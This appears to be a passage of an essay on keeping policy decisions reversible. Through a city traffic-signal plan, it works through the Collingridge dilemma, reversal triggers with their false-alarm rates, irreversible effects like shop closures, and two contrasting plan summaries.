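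David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which is also the idea behind reversible plans. But slow effects can make an initially reversible plan hard to reverse.

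The new signals are an example. A technician could restore the old timings overnight, but the new traffic would still be there. Suppose traffic grows by 1% a year until it has filled the extra capacity after ten years. If the city then restored the old timings, it would have 10% more traffic on its original capacity, and the average commute would jump from 30 minutes to about 33. It would stay above 30 minutes until people gave up the extra trips, and some would already have bought houses that require those trips.

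Acting earlier would be cheaper, but early signs are unreliable. Suppose the city knows roughly how much traffic it would have had without the plan, and each year's count normally varies from that level by about 2% in either direction. Suppose it also agrees to restore the old timings if traffic exceeds that level by a set amount.

| Trigger | Year in which new traffic alone reaches it | Chance of a false alarm within ten years if the plan adds no traffic | Average commute just after reversal |
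| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Year 2 | 82% | 30.6 minutes |
| 5% | Year 5 | 6% | 31.5 minutes |

The lower trigger would probably lead the city to abandon even a plan that added no traffic, while the higher one would delay reversal until it was more painful. Comparing many cities would reduce the false alarms, as would watching for earlier signs, such as applications to build houses near the ring road, provided that these do come before the traffic.

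Some effects can't be undone, however much the city spends. If shops close because of the new signals, they may not reopen when the city restores the old ones, since customers have formed new habits. The U.S. Supreme Court records in a note that the version of US environmental law in force when the board studied the railway required agencies to report "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". A plan summary could likewise state separately which actions the city can reverse and which effects would remain.

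The council must also be willing to end the plan. After five years, people who bought houses near the ring road will oppose a return to the old timings, while those who would benefit may not realise it. The council could let the plan expire after two years unless it votes to renew it, so that supporters have to make their case again. It could also start with a few junctions, which would limit the harm and the number of people who come to depend on the plan.

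Monitoring and forecasting can therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. New traffic builds slowly but fairly predictably, so the city can rely on a forecast long before traffic counts show a clear change. It is much harder to predict which street will decline, but a row of empty shops is easy to see, and the council can help that street without reversing the whole plan. Neither method works well for an effect that is both slow and unpredictable, such as a gradual change in how much influence residents have over their city. If nobody thought to measure that influence, no trigger will respond when it changes.

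### The traffic plan summarised twice

If the argument for foresight is right, the summary can rely mainly on a knowledge promise:

> The new timings will cut the average commute from 30 to 27 minutes at first. New traffic will bring it back to between 28.5 and 30 minutes within ten years. There is a 75% chance that one of the three shopping streets will lose over a fifth of its shops. The northern street is most at risk (45%), because many of its customers cross the ring road on foot. More homes will go up on the outskirts, and I cannot tell whether this will do more good than harm. I have listed every effect I foresee with at least a 5% chance of taking 1,000 hours a day from residents in total, or an hour a day from any one resident. I modelled traffic, buses, shops and housing for 20 years, and the city's auditors may inspect my working.

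If the argument for unpredictability is right, the planner has less to forecast and the council has more to promise:

> Once all 400 junctions have new timings, the average commute will fall from 30 to about 27 minutes at first. I cannot say how long this will last. In other cities, new traffic has often cancelled half or more of such a gain. A shopping street may decline, but I cannot tell which. There will probably be other effects that neither I nor anyone else can foresee. The city will begin with 20 junctions and publish traffic counts and the number of empty shops every month. If more than 12% of the shops on any street stay empty for three months, the council will pause the plan and vote on whether to continue. The plan ends after two years unless the council renews it. The city can restore the old timings overnight, but closed shops may not reopen and new houses will remain.
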